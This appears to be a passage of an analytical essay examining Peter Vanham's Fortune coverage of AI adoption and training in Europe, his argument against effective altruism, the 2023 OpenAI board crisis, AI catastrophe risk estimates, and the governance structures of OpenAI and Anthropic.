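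Vanham relied on a market forecast from Matthias Tauber of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who expected the market for AI in health care to grow by 85% a year for four years and reach $22 billion by the end of 2027. Tauber called it "a pot of gold". His forecast implies almost twelvefold growth from a starting value of about $1.9 billion. It covers sales and doesn't measure whether patients get better care.

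Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also wanted "clear rules of the road" when Vanham interviewed him that February. Brittin and Jakobs both sell AI to other organisations, and a hospital or a shoemaker will buy it more readily if the law makes clear who is responsible for mistakes. Hudson, Rowe and Hieronimus, who run companies that mainly use AI themselves, did not call for AI rules in these interviews. Neither Brittin nor Jakobs named a rule he would accept even if it hurt his own company, and Vanham did not press them for one.

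### Training Europe's workers

Vanham put more emphasis on training. On 30 January 2024, he reported in Fortune on a BCG survey of 1,400 executives. More than 86% of the European companies ranked investment in AI among their top three priorities for the year, the highest share in the world. But only one in 20 of them had trained more than a quarter of their workers to use AI, the lowest share anywhere. BCG considers a quarter the minimum for AI to catch on across a company.

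Tauber, who led BCG in Europe, rated the region's "AI readiness" at 60% of the American level and half the Middle Eastern level. He advised companies to use AI in more than one place, to teach staff about older kinds of AI as well as generative AI, and to change how they work. Vanham passed on this advice without mentioning that BCG sells companies help with these changes. The piece doesn't include the number of European executives surveyed or BCG's method for calculating readiness, so the figures are better evidence that Europe is behind than of how far behind it is.

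A week later, Vanham covered another reason for adopting AI, a shortage of workers. *Europe faces an aging population and a shrinking workforce* (Vanham and Gordon, 2024) reported a projection that Europe's median age would reach 48 by 2050, almost five years higher than in 2024. Svenja Gudell, chief economist of the jobs site Indeed, saw AI as a way to cope with the shortage. Deko Idekoba, chief executive of Indeed's parent company, told Vanham that in Japan "100% of people agree we need more AI". Vanham did not question the figure, although no national survey finds unanimous agreement.

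Japan shows why attitudes might differ. Around 30% of its people are 65 or older, restaurants use robots to serve food, and a robot that fills a vacancy doesn't take anyone's job. But AI may not do the jobs that lack workers. A country can be short of carers for the elderly while its insurers lay off clerks who may be unwilling or unable to become carers. Gudell herself thought that almost no developed country could fill its jobs without immigrants. Vanham concluded that European companies were unlikely to catch up with American language models, so they should build applications that help older workers or take over tasks for which there are too few people.

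In February 2024 Google offered €25 million for AI training in Europe. *Google is investing €25 million in training EU's workers on AI* (Vanham and Abrams, 2024) opened with a mocking comparison to David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas*, in which visitors from an advanced society arrive in a less advanced one. Brittin called the money a seed fund that could help programmes reach millions of people if governments, companies and unions joined in. €10 million of the money would go first to workers at risk of being left behind, according to Google's *Launching the AI Opportunity Initiative for Europe*.

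Vanham suspected that Google would earn its money back several times over. He cited research, which he disclosed Google had commissioned, estimating that AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU economy and save the average worker more than 70 hours a year. These figures don't support his point about Google's return, because they estimate a gain for the whole economy, and Google would get only part of it. They also don't show who would benefit from the 70 hours, almost two working weeks. An employer could give workers the time off, ask them to produce more, or employ fewer of them.

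### Whether European companies have caught up

By September 2025 Tauber had become more optimistic. He said in Fortune's *There’s more to life than LLMs, or why Europe needn’t fall behind* (2025) that he saw no difference in AI adoption between European and American companies. This doesn't strictly contradict his 60%, which was about readiness, not adoption. But surveys of workers still found a gap in 2026, when 43% of Americans and 32% of Europeans used AI for their jobs. Gallup sought the views of senior leaders at 40 major European companies for its *Culture of AI Benchmark Report*, which also places Europe behind the rest of the world and attributes this to organisational culture, not a shortage of capital.

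Employees have been less positive than executives about training. In interviews with 5,342 employees in eleven EU countries in early 2024, 61% expected to need new skills because of AI, and 44% thought their employer was unlikely to provide the training (Job Market Monitor, 2025). That October, Fortune (2024) published a survey of more than 26,000 European workers, conducted with the research firm Great Place To Work. At a typical workplace, 25% said their employer was investing meaningfully in their ability to use AI, and 34% were excited to use it.

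The research firm Forrester later found that 39% of employees in Europe had received formal AI training, compared with 52% in the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *AI training gap puts Europe at a disadvantage*. In March 2026, Google announced another $30 million for its European training fund in *Introducing AI Works for Europe* and said it had trained 21 million Europeans since 2015. That total includes people who learned other digital skills, and most of the period came before ChatGPT.

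Europe therefore still trails the United States in training, as BCG found in 2024. The figures of one in 20 and 39% can't show whether European companies have improved, because BCG counted companies that had trained more than a quarter of their staff, while Forrester counted employees who had received any formal training. Neither figure measures how much people learned. For example, the insurer could put all 400 letter-writers through a one-hour online course and report that it had trained everyone.

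## His own argument: how a company makes its money

Vanham rarely asked executives who should control an AI company or what should guide it. He came closest to answering those questions himself in an Impact Report essay of 4 January 2024, *Effective altruism promises the greatest impact* (Vanham, 2024). He used the failures of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to argue against effective altruism, which had followers at both companies. He offered no plan for governing AI, but he did say what he thinks matters most in any company.

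### The case against effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, then compare ways of working on them. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, says they do this mainly because some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and most of his leadership team were "devoted effective altruists", according to a Financial Times essay that Vanham quotes. FTX defrauded its customers on a massive scale. Vanham's explanation is that effective altruism guides how people spend their money and time, not how companies make money. Suppose a founder has $50 million to give away. The movement's research can help him choose between malaria nets and vaccines, but the answer is the same whether he earned the money honestly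 or took it from his customers.

Vanham credits this objection to Isaac Getz, his former thesis advisor and a professor at ESCP Business School, who had a book coming out on the "altruistic enterprise". Getz described effective altruists as "enlightened capitalists" with a science degree. He said they calculate the return on their donations while the companies that generated the money carry on as before.

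Vanham then argued that effective altruism often loses out, even among its own followers, because it depends on individual contributions instead of market forces. His example was OpenAI. At least two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had ties to the movement, and on paper they had power over the company, but they lost to people more interested in immediate business opportunities. Getz concluded that OpenAI would make money first and work out how to use it later, which he called "effective altruism in action". That description is odd, because by Vanham's account the effective altruists lost.

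"What matters most for a company, I believe, is how it makes its money," Vanham wrote. He thinks how it spends the money is up to its shareholders, and Milton Friedman also wanted to leave giving to them. Unlike Friedman, Vanham thinks a business should pursue a purpose greater than profit and benefit society through what it sells.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In an announcement quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), the board said it did so because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman. It did not need any investor's permission, according to a headline in Fortune's *OpenAI* archive.

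The directors gave in after less than a week. On 21 November, Gordon and Murray (2023) reported in *What happens when you chase purpose without profit?* that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and that more than 90% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Altman was chief executive again the next day.

Vanham wrote that the board opposed Altman partly because he was too willing to take risks with generative AI for profit. The announcement of his dismissal did not give this reason. In March 2024, two months after the essay, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development.

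That summary came from a company that Altman was running again, and later reporting has cast doubt on the review. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an investigation which found that the review had looked narrowly for specific crimes and that no report was released. Many current and former employees told the investigation's reporters that they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* introduces Farrow's account of more than 17,000 words, which again gives Altman's alleged lying as the reason for his dismissal.

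There is therefore better evidence that the dispute was over honesty than over profit. The two are hard to separate completely, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a product is safe to release.

Vanham was also more confident about the role of effective altruism than the colleague whose reporting he used. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) named Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner as the two directors with ties to the movement, but thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis. Roberts was also unsure whether Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who reportedly led the move against Altman, belonged to it. Vanham described an "EA vs. EA showdown", reasoning that Altman and Sutskever had paid lip service to the movement's principles.

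During the crisis, Vanham had explained the staff's power differently. In *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California*, Vanham and Gordon (2023) pointed to the state's ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from taking their knowledge to a rival. The ban let Microsoft hire OpenAI's leaders overnight and made the staff's threat to follow them credible. In China such an agreement can bar someone from working for competitors for up to two years, and Vanham thought a similar revolt at France's Mistral would have been "dead in the water". The non-compete explanation came from Sampsa Samila, the IESE professor he had quoted in April on lobbying.

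This is a better explanation than the one he gave in January, because it identifies how the directors lost their power. Much of an AI company's value lies in what its staff know, and California law lets them take that knowledge to another company. They could have revolted in the same way against directors with no ties to effective altruism. In November, Vanham thought the law had played "a positive role" by helping Silicon Valley thrive while the leadership of a promising company fumbled. Six weeks later, he used the outcome of the same revolt as evidence that effective altruists lose to business.

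Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, drew a simpler lesson in the edition of 21 November. He preferred the for-profit model, in which people who invent valuable technology get rich and powerful, to the confusion of a committee acting as "keepers of true purpose". Vanham did not go that far. He wanted companies to have a purpose beyond profit, but as part of the business itself.

### The 4% estimate

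Vanham wrote that effective altruist researchers put the risk of a "major AI disaster" within 100 years at 4% and ranked it alongside a nuclear disaster. He gave no source and did not define the term.

The closest match is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, although nothing confirms that Vanham used it. The paper estimates the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff collected roughly comparable cases, such as species that died out after humans arrived and inventions that once seemed threatening, and worked out how often they ended in catastrophe. Different ways of combining the cases gave chances from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The 4% is therefore the top of a range of averages, and it covers only extinction, over about half a century rather than a full one. Freitas-Groff called the work a "rough, non-academic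 exercise".

Others in the movement gave higher figures. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, guessed in its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It acknowledged that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%.

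The comparison with nuclear disaster is doubtful too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. A 4% risk from AI would be 40 times as high. Vanham's comparison could still hold for smaller disasters, but he doesn't specify what size he means. His main argument doesn't depend on the number, only on some directors having taken the danger seriously.

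### Objections, and a reply for Vanham

The movement's website partly supports his description. *Find the best ways to help others* asks how people can do the most good with their "time, money, and resources", which is a question for individuals, not companies. But people spend much of their time at work. Hilton advised mid-career professionals to pick a problem, find a cost-effective way to solve it that fits their skills, and avoid doing harm. Anyone who takes avoiding harm seriously has to consider how their employer makes its money. Bankman-Fried's case shows that a follower of the movement can hear this advice and still fail to follow it.

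Getz's claim that effective altruists need only "sign a check" fits OpenAI especially badly. Toner and McCauley were there as board members, not donors, and they helped to remove the company's chief executive. Whether or not that was wise, they were trying to change a company from the inside, which Getz himself considered much harder than giving money away.

OpenAI's legal structure is a more serious problem for Vanham's argument. From 2019 a nonprofit controlled the company's for-profit arm, and OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit. The cap was mainly a rule about who receives the profits, though it also gave those investors less reason to push for extreme ones. The nonprofit's control directly affected how the company earned money, because its directors could delay a product or refuse to sell it. OpenAI's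 founders had therefore written rules about how the company could make money years before Vanham complained that effective altruism ignores the subject.

The best reply on his behalf is that such rules don't change how the company makes money. Suppose an AI company supplies the model that drafts an insurer's replies to claims. If the company charges per letter, it earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one, and a cautious board gives up revenue whenever it delays a release for more testing. If the contract makes the company pay compensation for every wrong refusal, testing can save more than it costs. The sales staff and the board then want much the same thing, so the board seldom needs to use its veto.

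A broken promise at OpenAI supports this reply. The company had pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on AI safety, but never delivered it, according to reporting by Fortune's Jeremy Kahn. *The stakeholder capitalism movement is poised to lose two of its champions* (Vanham and Gordon, 2024) carried that reporting as a news item. Team members said that OpenAI's leadership had consistently denied their requests for more access to chips. One of them, Jan Leike, resigned and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Using chips for safety research left fewer to train and run the models that OpenAI sold.

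But the reply works only for harms that someone can trace to the supplier and charge for. No contract can compensate people for extinction, and a company that causes a smaller catastrophe may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage. Companies will profit from being careful about such risks only if a law makes carelessness expensive before the harm occurs, which supports Yang's case for public safeguards. Vanham's test also misses differences between companies that make money the same way. Two of them could sell the same kind of chatbot at the same price, one after six months of safety testing and the other after a week.

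### Who could make a company change

In the January essay, Vanham doesn't explain who would get a company to earn its money differently. He discussed possible answers in other pieces, but none of them is about AI. Fortune's list of his headlines from 25 October 2023 to 22 May 2024 includes one about the crisis at OpenAI and none about how boards oversee AI.

A company may ask governments for help. In *The promise and peril of Microsoft's ESG policy plays*, Vanham (2023) interviewed Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, who had called on all governments to adopt firm policies on carbon and electricity. She said Microsoft takes a public position only when an issue affects its customers' use of technology, its employees and the rest of its business.

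Vanham compared the campaign with the company's results. Microsoft had promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, but in 2022 its business grew by 18% and its emissions fell by only 0.5%. He concluded that the campaign began to look like a defence against criticism of Microsoft's slow progress. He had figures to apply his test to Microsoft, but his essay on effective altruism gives no comparable information about OpenAI, such as what it sold, to whom, or how much of its revenue came from uses that worried the board.

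Vanham was sceptical about relying on directors. In *What Exxon and Elon tell us* (Vanham, 2024), he called shareholder primacy in corporate America "largely a myth", because chief executives and chairmen hold the most power, followed by boards. A Delaware judge had just struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, ruling that the board had not properly protected shareholders. Exxon was still suing an activist shareholder that had already withdrawn its climate proposal. Vanham wanted guardrails to ensure that directors act in the interest of the company and its shareholders. He didn't mention OpenAI, which was already a good example of a company whose chief executive had more power than the board above him.

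That same month he considered whether shareholders might do better. On 14 February, Vanham and Gordon (2024), in *BlackRock’s push for shareholder democracy may undercut its devotion to stakeholder capitalism*, covered BlackRock's decision to let small investors, with $2.6 trillion between them, vote at company meetings. They called shareholder voting "the purest form of shareholder primacy". Two weeks later, Vanham (2024), in *This proxy season, watch for signs of shareholder, not stakeholder, primacy*, wrote that he had "historically favored stakeholder capitalism" but was now intrigued by the idea that its opposite might be the better tactic.

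The idea came from Sara Murphy of the Shareholder Commons, a campaign group. Most diversified investors own a little of everything, so when one company harms the rest of the economy, they lose money on their other shares. Her group wanted retailers such as Walmart to pay a living wage. That would cost Walmart money, but the workers would spend their wages at other companies. Vanham called this "at least partially true", noting that listed companies account for about a fifth of American employment.

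The same reasoning would apply to an AI company with public shareholders. Imagine it earns an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, and the model's faults cost other listed companies $3 billion. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains $10 million and loses $30 million, so she should vote for a delay. But this reasoning covers only harms that affect share prices. If a family loses its home because a model wrongly refused an insurance claim, her portfolio may not change.

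Vanham admitted that the tactic was a little Machiavellian. He still had the same aims but was somewhat less confident that stakeholder capitalism could achieve them. By May 2024 he was reporting that many companies that had embraced it laid off thousands of people and raised prices once the post-COVID boom ended. David Bach, the incoming dean of IMD Business School, told him that the movement had taken two steps forward and one back. Vanham added that the era of "loudly professing" such beliefs was over.

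### The test applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. The foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

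By Vanham's test, this is a small change, because OpenAI had the same products and customers the next day. That seems to be a weakness in the test, since without a cap investors have more to gain from very large profits and may press the company harder to pursue them. Getz's criticism fits the new arrangement better than it fitted the old board, because the foundation's spending depends on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain.

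At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by contrast, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and stockholders elect the rest. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they don't profit from a risky launch. Murphy's diversified investor could use her vote to press for a delay, but it would help elect only a minority of the directors.

Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge doesn't count under Vanham's test, because it concerns how they spend money the company has already made for them. The trust is more relevant, since the directors it elects could stop Anthropic from selling something profitable but dangerous, though they could also decide not to. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where its staff are as free to leave for a competitor as OpenAI's were in 2023. If the trust's directors ever dismissed the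 chief executive, staff could send them a letter threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did that year.
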